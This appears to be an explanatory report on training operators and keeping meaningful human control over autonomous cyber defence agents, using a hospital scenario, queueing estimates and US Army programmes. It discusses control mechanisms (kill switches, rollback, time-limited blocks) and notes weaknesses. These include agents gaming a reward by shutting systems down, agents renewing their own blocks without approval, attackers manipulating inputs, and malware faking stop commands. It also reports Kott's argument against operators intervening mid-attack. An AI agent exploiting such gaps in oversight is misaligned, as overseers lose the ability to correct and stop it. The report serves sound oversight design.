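# Training operators and keeping meaningful human control over autonomous cyber defence systems

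## What autonomous cyber defence is and what its operators are there to do

Autonomous cyber defence is software that detects attacks on a computer network and acts against them without a person approving each action. The action is usually containment, a step that limits an attack, such as disconnecting a computer or suspending a user's account. Companies, public bodies and armed forces are interested in it because some attacks do their damage faster than a person can read a warning.

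An operator, usually a security analyst, is responsible for supervising, directing or stopping the system while it is in use. The position is awkward because organisations buy the system to act faster than an analyst can, but when it disconnects the wrong computer, the analyst has to notice, fix the mistake and answer for it.

### From alert to containment

Most large organisations defend their networks through a security operations centre (SOC), a team of analysts and their tools. The analysts work from alerts. Computers, firewalls and login systems record what happens on the network. Detection software compares those records with known signs of attack, or with the network's normal behaviour, and raises an alert when it finds a match or something unusual.

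An analyst then triages the alert, which means deciding whether it deserves attention. Many alerts do not. A false positive is a harmless event that the system classifies as an attack, while a false negative is a real attack that the system classifies as harmless (and may produce no alert at all). If the alert does deserve attention, an analyst investigates which account logged in, from where, which files it touched and whether other machines show the same traces. Somebody then decides whether and how to contain the attack. Finally, the team removes the attacker's software, restores files from backups and reconnects whatever it disconnected during containment.

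Software has long done most of the detection, and it is now gradually taking over the later steps. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a group of cooperating AI agents in the core network of a large telecoms operator. It reports that the agents cut the average times to detect and respond to threats by 40% and the human work involved by a factor of twelve.

Organisations have been slower to hand over containment because a mistaken disconnection stops other people's work, whereas a mistaken alert only wastes an analyst's time. But slow containment gives an attack more time to do damage. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of HermeticWiper, malicious software that deletes the files a computer needs to start up. Russia released it against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it and worked out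 how to identify it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month into the war, because a person or an automated system also had to act on every threatened machine in time.

### A definition, and what organisations have deployed

Lohn and colleagues, writing for research centres at Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute, interviewed 23 experts and found that "autonomous cyber defence" meant markedly different things to different people. They therefore separated autonomy for detection (spotting, analysing and characterising attacks) from autonomy for action (defending, responding and protecting). Researchers had largely neglected action, and the team's literature review found five times as many applications in detection as in response.

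The report's working definition, given in full in the American edition, CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, covers systems that harden a network, manage its devices, detect threats, respond to intrusions and recover from them, all "without direct human tasking". Such a system must devise its own courses of action, which must be "safe, proportionate and effective". It works only inside the organisation's own network, never against the attacker's machines, and only within bounds that people have authorised. People stop doing the detailed work and become "choreographers, examiners, coaches and auditors".

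Lohn and colleagues found that, as of June 2023, nobody had put into operation an autonomous cyber defence system that met that definition. The definition covers only systems that work out a response to the situation in front of them. It excludes tools that follow a fixed rule, such as the antivirus programs that had been quarantining files by themselves for decades and the many login systems that lock an account after too many wrong passwords.

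Some of that has since reached the market. In July 2026 the security company Blackpoint Cyber put on general sale an agent that acts by itself to contain attacks on user accounts in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace when its confidence is high, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). This is autonomy for action, but only over a small part of a network's defence. The launch is not evidence of how often such a tool suspends the wrong person's account. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (November 2026) sets out a reference architecture for "governed, agentic defense", which is a design for customers to build from.

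Military work looks further from daily use. Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme is working on military networks and platforms that can defend themselves against a cyberattack and recover from it unaided, according to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*. Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *ARCD Newsletter* (2025) reports that the programme had funded more than £20 million of research over four years and that its highlight of the year was a demonstration day. The US Army has been developing its own defence agents.

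In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) judge that predefined rules and human oversight still constrain most current systems, while newer approaches adapt more to context and move toward greater autonomy. That seems fair. The 2023 finding is out of date for narrow tasks, but there is still little public evidence that anyone has deployed the broad system that the definition describes.

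### Two kinds of agent

What an operator has to do depends partly on how the agent works, and there are two main designs.

The first uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent takes an action in a simulated network, a program scores the result (this score is called the reward), and training adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. The simulations have been small. In the second CAGE Challenge, a public competition for such agents, the network had thirteen computers. The defender had 158 possible actions, such as cleaning an infected computer or setting up a decoy, and the winning entry chose from only 36 of them.

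This way of training creates two problems for the operator. The first is that the agent maximises its score, whether or not that achieves what the designers intended. Lohn and colleagues point out that an agent told to keep malware off all systems could do so by turning them all off. The second is that training fits the agent to its simulated network. Agents at this stage struggle when the simulation changes even slightly, and the designers fix the list of devices and actions before training starts. The operator therefore needs to know what sort of network the agent trained on and to keep checking whether the real network still resembles it. According to *COHORT* (2026), agents of this kind remain opaque, so the operator can learn little about this from the agent itself.

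The second design builds the agent on a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, which learns from enormous amounts of text. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, writing in *The Cyber Defense Review*, describe this technology as predominant among autonomous systems. Such an agent already has general knowledge of attacks, so it does not start from nothing in each new network. It can also write out reasons for what it proposes, which the operator can question but also has to check, because a fluent explanation can be false. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites surveys indicating that unconstrained reasoning by these agents can increase operational risk in uncertain situations.

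Roughly, then, the operator of a reinforcement learning agent judges it by its pattern of behaviour, and the operator of a language model agent compares its stated reasons with the logs. The distinction between the two kinds of agent is already becoming less clear. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses a language model with cybersecurity expertise to teach a small reinforcement learning agent, to help it avoid the poor decisions that such agents make early in training. The trained agent needs less computing power than a language model, but its operator presumably loses the written reasons that the teacher could have supplied.

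Attackers can target either design. Lohn and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can manipulate an AI system's inputs to make it take whichever wrong decision they choose, so an operator has to allow for the possibility that this is happening.

### A hospital at night, and three ways to supervise

Suppose a hospital has 3,000 computers and a defence agent that is allowed to disconnect any of them when it finds signs of an attack. One of these computers is the server that holds patient records, including allergies, drug doses and test results. Only one analyst is on duty at night.

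At 2:40 one morning, an account on a hospital's records server starts opening and rewriting thousands of files a minute. This could be ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand money for the key, or it could be a scheduled conversion of old records to a new format. If it is ransomware, the hospital may lose its records within minutes unless the server is disconnected, but disconnecting it during a conversion would needlessly make doctors and nurses lose access to the records.

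What happens next depends on how the hospital has chosen to supervise its agent.

- **Approval mode**, which people often call "human in the loop": the agent proposes to disconnect the server and waits. Nothing happens until the analyst says yes.
- **Veto mode**, or "human on the loop": the agent disconnects the server at once, while the analyst watches and can stop or reverse the action. If the analyst does nothing, the disconnection stands.
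- **Full autonomy**: the agent disconnects the server and nobody supervises it in real time. People set its limits beforehand and read its logs afterwards.

Approval mode gives the analyst the most say, but Lohn and colleagues observe that an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step. They add that human defenders are sometimes fast enough, because large files take time to copy and some attackers deliberately work slowly to avoid detection.

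A single agent can also work in several modes. The hospital might let it disconnect an office laptop by itself but require it to ask before touching the records server. Lohn and colleagues suggest setting autonomy this way, by the complexity of an action and the impact of an error. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes a more flexible arrangement, in which a score determines whether the agent goes ahead or refers the case to a person. The system calculates this score from the quality of its explanation, the sufficiency of the evidence and the consistency of its policy. An analyst would need to understand the score well, since it controls which cases the analyst gets to decide.

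### Meaningful human control

In each of these modes, the hospital could truthfully say that a human is in control, but that control might not be meaningful. The term "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about weapons.

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Its *Killer Robots* (2013) criticised UK government policy. Ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that an unmanned aircraft could, under certain conditions, legally fire based on its own sensors alone. If "human control" allowed this, the promise meant very little. Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, which required that the operator have adequate information, that a person take a positive action to start the attack, and that the people responsible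 be accountable for the outcome.

Applied literally to network defence, the second requirement would permit only approval mode. A later paper, Article 36's *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), is less restrictive. It calls for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely human judgement with a potential for timely intervention, and accountability. Veto mode could meet these requirements, and approval mode could fail them, because a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not count as being in control. According to the paper, control also weakens as a system operates over a larger area and for a longer time, because the results become harder to predict. Both concerns apply to a defence agent that covers a whole network around the clock.

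It also matters what the human controls. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were using "meaningful human control" for weapon systems, for their critical functions and for individual attacks without specifying which. The same ambiguity arises at the hospital, where somebody may well be able to switch the whole agent off but have no say over whether it disconnects the records server tonight.

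The most influential attempt at a theory of meaningful human control is by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons. The test is what the system would do if the circumstances were different. One image classifier told wolves from huskies with great success, but it was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. An agent that disconnects any machine where files are changing quickly has the same defect. It will catch ransomware, but it will also cut off a hospital machine that is converting records. The agent should also respond to the hospital's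 reason for defending its network, which is to protect patients, so surgery in progress ought to change what the agent does.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A person can easily have one kind of understanding without the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a machine's limits but assume that responsibility lies with the military commanders, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the machine because they have too little training or experience with it. Everyone involved means well, but the system is still outside meaningful human control. The same would be true at the hospital if only the supplier's engineers knew that the agent never encountered a records conversion in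 training, and only the night analyst knew who would have to explain an outage.

Human control has to be informed because operators may trust a computer's results over their own experience or judgement (automation bias). The problem gets worse when operators have had little training and cannot see how the system works. Assigning a person to monitor the system addresses neither cause, so the organisation has to train its operators to work with the system, and the developer has to make the system comprehensible enough for that training to be useful.

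*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) tries to turn the philosophy into something engineers can apply. Calvert, a transport researcher also at Delft, maps everyone who can influence an autonomous system, from the user and any remote supervisor to designers, regulators and society at large. User training is a separate component of the map. Operators get better at control through experience on the job and through deliberate training from outside, and the framework treats both as updates to the system, much like a new version of the software. Calvert also reports three policies for controlling weapons that correspond fairly well to the supervision modes. Under "denied" autonomy a person controls all critical events, under "supervised" autonomy people monitor and intervene, and under "boxed" autonomy a person confines the system to limits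 fixed in advance.

Calvert built the framework from literature on defence, automated driving and healthcare, so network security will need its own version. It also identifies who should have control, which is easier than finding out whether they have it.

The engineer Mary Cummings raises a serious objection to insisting on human control. As Calvert describes her position, people make mistakes when they work with automation, and automated systems outperform people at various tasks, so it would be better to certify the systems for those tasks. Calvert answers that certification is itself a form of human control, exercised at a distance by whoever does the certifying. That is true, but a certificate records how a system performed in tests, and Lohn and colleagues concede that perfect test coverage is impossible in networks that never stop changing. Someone still has to handle the situations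 that the tests did not cover.

### Knowledge, time, means and authority

In practice, the analyst on duty needs four things: knowledge of what the agent is doing and what will result, time to judge and act, technical means to stop or reverse an action, and authority to use those means. As the hospital example shows, more of one does not make up for a lack of another.

Suppose the analyst lacks this knowledge. The agent, working in approval mode, asks for permission to isolate a machine shown only as a serial number. Nobody has told the analyst that this machine holds the patient records, or that a conversion is due tonight. The activity looks like ransomware, so the analyst approves. The log will show that a human made the decision, which is true only in a thin sense.

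An analyst who has that knowledge may still not have time to use it. In veto mode, the agent disconnects the server in under a second. The analyst, busy with another alert, sees the notice eleven minutes later and recognises the mistake immediately, but the wards have been without access to records in the meantime. In approval mode, the agent waits for the analyst, so if the ransomware had been real, it might have finished encrypting files while the analyst was still reading.

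Operators' means of control can fail in ways that nobody discovers until they are needed. One of Lohn and colleagues' requirements for a trustworthy system is that operators can redirect or terminate it. Our analyst has a stop button that prevents the agent from taking further action, but the server stays offline after it is pressed. Reconnecting the server requires an administrator's account, which the agent suspended as part of the same response.

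Authority is the condition that software cannot supply. The analyst might understand the situation, have ten minutes to act and be able to reconnect the server with two clicks, but still lack authority because hospital rules reserve decisions about the records server for the head of IT, who is asleep and not answering the phone. Lohn and colleagues note that even human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without further approval. An analyst can also have formal authority but be discouraged from using it. If the hospital would blame the analyst for any attack that got through, but nobody for an outage that the agent caused, the analyst's safest choice is to leave the server off.

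## How authority is divided between the operator and the system

Before an organisation decides which actions an operator should approve, it has to work out whether the operator would have time to review them. Approval mode can stop an attack only if the operator can get to the request and review it before the attack does harm. The wait before review is easy to overlook because it depends more on how many other requests have come in than on the operator's skill.

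### Waiting for approval

Suppose a large SOC gets 60 containment requests an hour and an operator needs four minutes, on average, to review each one. That load is heavy but plausible. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day, and 60 requests an hour is about a third of that.

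Those requests take 240 minutes to review each hour, which four operators can manage only if none of them is ever idle. But requests arrive at random, so an operator may have nothing to review for several minutes before five requests arrive together. The operators cannot make up the lost time, so they fall further and further behind.

With more than four operators the queue settles down, and a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

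average wait = P ÷ (n × r − a)

Here *a* is the number of requests that arrive per minute (1), *n* is the number of operators, and *r* is the number of requests that one operator can review per minute (0.25). The part in brackets is therefore the team's spare capacity. *P* is the chance that a new request finds every operator busy, which comes from a longer formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges. With five operators, *P* is 0.55 and the spare capacity is 0.25, so the average wait is about 2.2 minutes. With six, *P* falls to 0.28 and the spare capacity doubles, so the average wait is about 0.6 minutes. (This assumes that requests arrive independently of one another, that most reviews are short and a few are long, and that operators take requests in order.)

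For comparison, security companies measure the speed of attacks by "breakout time", the time between an attacker's first access and their move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. The fastest case a year earlier took 51 seconds, according to CyberScoop. ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes and a fastest time of four minutes. Both companies sell defence products and count only the intrusions they see, so the agreement between their averages is more informative than either company's fastest case. Breakout may not be the attacker's goal, but once it has happened, disconnecting one computer no longer contains the attack.

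| Operators | Average wait | Average wait plus review | Requests that take over 4 minutes | Requests that take over 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually | Nearly all, eventually |
| 5 | 2.2 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 57% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 0.6 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 43% | 0.09% |
| Unlimited | None | 4 minutes | 37% | 0.07% |

Five operators look sufficient against an average attacker. Against a four-minute attacker, they would be too late more than half the time. Hiring more operators would help only up to a point, because extra staff shorten the wait for a review but not the review itself. Against a 27-second attacker, about nine in ten requests would take too long even with unlimited staff.

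Operators have less time than the table shows, because breakout time starts when the attacker gets in, so the 29 minutes must also cover detection. An attack can also lengthen the queue of requests. If it pushes the rate up to 90 requests an hour, five operators can review only 75 of them, and a request that arrives after an hour of this will wait 12 minutes or more.

Other defensive work leaves more time. According to an industry tracker cited in a Cipher Brief opinion article, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell below one day in 2026. A person could still approve an urgent repair within that time, but a committee that meets weekly would be too slow.

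### Whether operators should intervene at all

Even an operator who has time to act might do more harm than good. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, argues that a person who overrides a defence agent will usually do worse than the agent would have done. The chapter introduces a book about agents that run on the machines they defend, an idea that came out of a NATO research project. Kott admits that such an agent could disable important software or delete important data. He thinks human supervision is unlikely to help, though he accepts that it is a natural reaction to the risk.

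Kott argues by analogy with a self-driving car. If a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road, the passenger should grab the steering wheel only if the passenger is more likely than the car to avoid the collision. The passenger has driven less since buying the car and is probably less alert than its software, so the passenger should leave the wheel alone. Kott thinks a human's odds are even worse in cyber defence. Engineers designed cars for human drivers, but network traffic is mostly unsuited to human perception because there is too much of it and the events are too short.

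Kott still has people choose the agent's goals, select its training data and test it before deployment. Afterwards they watch how it behaves and, "in a deliberate fashion", change its goals and constraints while it keeps running. In Kott's view, they should not intervene in a fight that is already under way.

Kott argues by analogy and gives no figures for how often operators' overrides turn out to be right. The argument is most convincing where the outcome depends on reaction speed. But the passenger and the car see the same pedestrian, whereas an analyst sometimes knows something that the agent cannot detect. At the hospital, the analyst who has read tonight's maintenance schedule can recognise a records conversion without reacting faster than the agent. Kott is also describing a vehicle or robot with no security expert aboard and malware interfering with its communications, which differs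 from a staffed SOC. The chapter also allows an agent to contact a human controller when safety requires it.

Lohn and colleagues, writing in the same year, share some of this worry. Several of their interviewees warned that cyber operations could outpace human capacity, and Lohn and colleagues add that reinforcement learning agents may adopt tactics that people do not understand. But they conclude that people are not entirely outmatched, because some steps of an attack are slow. ReliaQuest, whose data supports this, describes attackers as splitting their efforts between four-minute sprints and "slow-burn persistence". Lohn and colleagues also think that people can guide and adjust an agent throughout an engagement. For example, the agent might isolate the first infected computer within a second, and the analyst might spend the next twenty minutes deciding which systems the agent should protect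 above almost all else.

Both sides would leave split-second containment to the agent and let people change its goals. They differ only on whether people should change those goals during an attack. In practice, that probably depends on what the operator knows that the agent does not, and on whether the organisation has given the operator commands that still make sense a few minutes later. For example, "keep the operating theatres connected" still makes sense after that delay, but "close that connection" may not.

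### Ways of dividing authority

The usual starting point is Lohn and colleagues' suggestion to set autonomy by the complexity of an action and the impact of an error. Mohsin and colleagues develop a similar idea into a five-level scale, from fully manual work (level 0) to an agent that manages whole incidents while analysts audit it (level 4). They also give each task an autonomy score between 0 and 1. Blocking an internet address that is known to be malicious scores 0.8 to 1, and investigating a previously unknown flaw scores 0.1 to 0.3.

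To use such a scheme, the operator has to know what each computer is for. Mohsin and colleagues report that organisations' inventories of their own equipment tend to be incomplete, so the scheme often fails at this point. Small actions also add up. An agent that disconnects 2,000 laptops one at a time has closed the hospital's offices, even though no single disconnection is a high-impact action.

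The same framework defines human control as *H* = 1 − *A*, where *A* is the system's autonomy. This is misleading because an analyst who approves every action without time to review it has a high *H* but little meaningful control. An analyst who can reliably reverse an agent's actions may have more control despite a lower *H*.

Another approach is for managers to decide in advance which actions the agent may take, on which machines, and how confident it must be that an attack is real. Kott's principle is to weigh the harm the agent might do against the losses if it does nothing. For example, if disconnecting a machine causes harm *D*, and doing so during a real attack prevents a loss of *L*, the agent should disconnect it when its confidence is above *D* ÷ *L*. That threshold is 2% for a laptop with *D* = 1 and *L* = 50, but 40% for a records server with *D* = 40 and *L* = 100, so a single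 threshold for the whole network would be wrong for nearly every machine.

The operator needs to know which limits are in force, who may change them, and whether the agent's reported confidence is accurate. About nine in ten of the cases it reports with 90% confidence should turn out to be attacks. Limits can become unsuitable when circumstances change after they are set. For example, *D* rises sharply for some machines during surgery, and the agent will keep using the old value unless a person or another system supplies the new one.

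Many organisations will want to start by letting the agent take reversible actions on its own. It can suspend an account or isolate a computer, but it has to ask before wiping one. The Cipher Brief's article also recommends distinguishing reversible from irreversible actions, and contained from uncontained effects, instead of applying a blanket rule about humans in the loop. The operator then needs to know how to undo each action and how long that takes. However, reversing a command may not reverse its effects. An analyst can easily reconnect a hospital server, but while it was offline a doctor may have prescribed a drug without seeing the patient's allergies. An agent may also take containment actions too readily because they are reversible, and an attacker who notices this can provoke it into disconnecting healthy machines.

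Time limits deal with part of that problem. The agent blocks a connection for, say, 15 minutes, and the block ends unless an operator renews it. The operator can then review the action while the protection is already in place. The limit has to be long enough to cover the wait in the queue as well as the review. With the five operators in the earlier example, a 15-minute block would expire before the review was complete in about 7% of cases, and a 30-minute block in about 0.3%. The operator also needs to know when each action expires and what happens then. An attacker can wait for the block to expire if the network then reopens, but if the agent keeps renewing its own blocks, they can continue indefinitely without an operator's approval.

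Automatic hand-back works in the other direction, with the agent returning a decision to the operator when it is uncertain, meets something unfamiliar or reaches one of its limits. An agent that is wrong but confident will not hand the decision back. Kott calls for a clear protocol for handing responsibility from an agent to a remote centre and back, and for rules that keep the two from interfering with each other if both are working at once. The operator who takes over needs to know what the agent has already done, what it was about to do and why it stopped, which is a lot to absorb during an attack. Unfamiliar attacks may also trigger many hand-backs at once, so that decisions queue for the operator again.

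The last resort is to stop the agent and roll back what it did. The hospital analyst's stop button only stopped the agent. Rollback works only if the system recorded the earlier state before acting. The operator must also know which actions are still in progress, in what order to undo them, and what will defend the network once the agent is off. Both stopping and rollback can fail under attack. Malware that blocks or fakes communications, as in Kott's scenario, could keep a stop command from arriving or send a false one. Rollback can also reconnect an infected machine, so the operator has to separate the agent's mistakes from its successes before rolling anything back.

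### Dividing authority at the hospital

The hospital has one analyst at night. If each review takes four minutes on average and six requests arrive in an hour, the average wait is under three minutes. At twelve requests an hour, the average rises to 16 minutes. The hospital can therefore require approval for only a few actions. The table shows one possible division of authority, with illustrative limits.

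| Action | Who decides | What the analyst must know | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside internet address | Agent, for 30 minutes | Which suppliers and clinics connect from outside | The attacker switches to another address |
| Disconnect an office laptop | Agent, up to 20 an hour, then hand-back | How many it has disconnected, and where | An attacker provokes false alarms to use up the limit |
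| Suspend an ordinary user's account | Agent; the analyst can reverse it | Whether the user is treating patients now | A doctor is locked out and cannot reach the analyst |
| Suspend an administrator's account | Agent, except for one emergency account | How to use the emergency account | An attacker steals the emergency account |
| Stop one account writing to the records server | Agent, for 30 minutes | What maintenance is due tonight | Ransomware moves to another account |
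| Disconnect the records server | Analyst, without needing the head of IT | How the wards work without records | Encryption finishes before the analyst answers |
| Disconnect a computer that runs medical equipment | Analyst, after speaking to the ward | Whether a patient depends on it now | The inventory lists it as an office computer |
| Wipe a computer | Analyst, after making a copy | Whether the copy is complete and clean | The copy contains the malware too |

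Under this division, the agent responds to the 2:40 a.m. incident by immediately blocking the suspicious account from writing to the records server. It then prompts the analyst to decide whether to disconnect the server itself. Doctors and nurses can still read the records. If the analyst finds a conversion on the maintenance schedule, the conversion resumes after a short interruption. If not, the ransomware can no longer use that account to write to the server, and the analyst has a few minutes to decide about disconnecting it.

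This is workable only if someone has tested whether a conversion still works after being interrupted. The agent must also be able to take the narrower action, which the supplier may not have provided for.

### Autonomy that changes with the situation

A fixed table of authority suits a predictable network, but the right division may change during an incident or as the agent gains a track record. *Adapt and Overcome* examined how people would want an AI teammate's autonomy to change during incident response. In a survey, 103 participants rated ten short scenarios set in different circumstances, and 22 of them then gave longer interviews. The results suggested that a team can set the agent's autonomy for each work cycle according to how formal and predictable the tasks are. For example, an agent could have more autonomy when disconnecting a laptop with familiar malware, which follows a written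 procedure, than when working out how an unknown intruder got in.

In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts favoured processes that were either entirely human or fully automated, and showed little desire for collaboration between the two. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually so that analysts accept it.

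Both studies measured opinions, so neither can show which arrangement stops more attacks or leaves operators with more control. Still, the larger survey is a reason for caution about designing a system around constant collaboration. Designers can respect both findings by varying autonomy between actions instead of having the operator and the system share each one. In most rows of the hospital's table, the decision clearly belongs to either the agent or the analyst. The analysts' preference for full automation is a weaker guide where errors could do serious harm, because the people who would suffer from an outage did not take part in the survey.

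Mohsin and colleagues tried changing the autonomy of an AI assistant, CyberAlly, in a simulated SOC. It used a language model that they had fine-tuned on two years of simulated incidents and on data from five defence exercises. The simulated seaport network had 55 virtual machines. Four attackers faced ten defenders in each exercise, and the attacks targeted sensors that measure water depth for ships, a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and an autonomous train.

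At first, analysts checked everything that CyberAlly flagged. As it proved accurate, they let it do routine classification under supervision, and later let it isolate computers and block addresses under specific rules. False positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts sometimes had to reverse blocks that CyberAlly was not supposed to impose.

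The study compares work with and without the assistant. It doesn't compare gradually increasing autonomy with fixed autonomy, so it can't show whether the gradual increase contributed to the gains. The most useful figures for judging the operator's control would be how many wrong blocks the analysts caught and how many they missed. The case study reports only that misclassifications were rare.

Giving an agent more authority because it has been accurate has a more general problem. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would make 300 containment decisions without a mistake about one time in twenty. An agent's record also covers only the kinds of cases that came up, so 300 correct decisions about phishing emails are little evidence that it should control the records server.

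### The US Army's programmes

The US Army faces these choices at a much larger scale and has been unusually public about them. On 27 April 2026, it gathered 14 technology executives at the Pentagon for a half-day exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In the scenario, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to launch continuous attacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond. The executives offered suggestions and took questions from officers, but the event did not measure how operators perform.

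The main result of the Army's AI cyber wargame was the question of whether the degree of human involvement should vary with the situation. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, raised it because the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for AI agents, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*.

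War raises *L*, the loss that containment prevents, but it also raises *D*, since disconnecting a supply system during a battle may lead to deaths. It therefore does not automatically favour more autonomy. The better argument for a wartime setting is that human approval will fail, whatever the stakes, if attacks arrive faster than people can review them. But if the setting loosens controls under heavy attack, an adversary can loosen them by attacking heavily. Someone must have the authority to switch the setting on, and preferably someone other than the agent should be required to switch it back.

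Project Griffin, which grew out of the exercise, is meant to produce IRON, a system that takes defensive action on the Army's networks when suspicious behaviour meets set thresholds. The Army's request to industry, reproduced in IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, calls for a system that can isolate computers, block malicious traffic and log every action. Administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, they must also have a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at higher tiers within seconds, and an "undo" function for commands that the agents trigger.

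This combines several of the methods above, including temporary firewall blocks, and treats stopping and undoing as separate requirements. A switch that works within seconds will stop few pending actions if the agent acts in milliseconds. IRON's commands also include repairing software flaws, and undoing a repair reopens the flaw. These are requirements for suppliers, so they are not evidence of what the finished system will do. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the pilot, worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

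Army Cyber Command is also building its own agents. It set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026, with about ten people, to create agents for particular jobs such as analysing a computer for signs of intrusion. Each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, much like a soldier, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" working on the military network. Eubank said then that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that no agent was accepting risk on its own behalf, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

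The agents start in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and later work inside the Army's network while people check and retrain them. The command plans to reduce its guardrails step by step. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents had yet strayed. This is encouraging, but it's the same kind of evidence as the 300 correct decisions, and the command has not published how many decisions the claim is based on.

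It is also hard to tell how closely people supervise these agents. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, quotes Eubank as saying that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". The article adds that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily, and that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. A daily check-in does not involve approving each action, so it could suit an agent that only searches for intruders but would be far too slow for one that disconnects computers. Eubank also said that an agent had finished in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. Nobody can check such work by repeating it, so the person in the loop must be judging samples, summaries or results, and the Army has not said which.

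## How operators keep an accurate picture of what the system is doing

At the hospital, the night analyst is allowed to disconnect the records server without first calling the head of IT, but that authority is of little use unless the analyst knows what the agent has already done about the problem. Researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. Much of their evidence comes from aviation, where crews have supervised autopilots for decades.

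### Three levels of awareness

Endsley (2000), in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, divides situation awareness into three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen in the near future. For the operator of a defence agent, these levels roughly mean knowing what the agent has done, why it did it, and what it will do next.

In the hospital example, it is 2:41 a.m., a minute after the files started changing. At level 1, the analyst knows that the agent has blocked one account from writing to the records server. At level 2, the analyst also knows that the agent reacted to how fast the account was rewriting files, and that a records conversion would look the same. At level 3, the analyst knows that the block will end at 3:10, and that the agent will block any other account that starts doing the same thing but will not disconnect the server without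 permission.

The analyst needs all this for the network as well as the agent. Someone who understands the agent perfectly but doesn't know that a conversion is due tonight will still make the wrong decision.

Endsley lists typical reactions of pilots to their automation: "What is it doing now?", "Why is it doing that?" and "Well I've never seen that before!" Pilots have the last reaction because some modes of the automation are so rare that neither training nor experience has covered them. Operators of defence agents probably face the same problem, since the agents take their most drastic actions only in response to very rare attacks.

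### Taking over after a period of automation

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how automation affects this awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey using an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The experiment compared five levels of automation: people decided everything themselves, the program advised them, it acted with their consent, it acted unless they vetoed it, or it decided everything. Then the program failed, and the participants had to decide without it.

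After the failure, people took longer to decide if the program had been making all the decisions than if they had been deciding for themselves all along. Endsley and Kiris also asked questions to measure situation awareness. Participants who had worked with automation had kept track of the basic facts (level 1) about as well as the others, but they understood less of what the facts meant (level 2). Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was passivity, because people take in less when they watch decisions than when they make them.

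When someone checks on a night analyst, the analyst may be able to list the agent's last five actions without understanding the incident.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a later experiment in which 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. The task had ten levels of automation. In some trials, the computer handed full control back to the student at random moments for a minute at a time. In others, the screen froze while the student answered questions about what was happening. Students eliminated the most boxes when they made the choices and the computer carried them out. They eliminated fewer when the computer also helped to work out a strategy.

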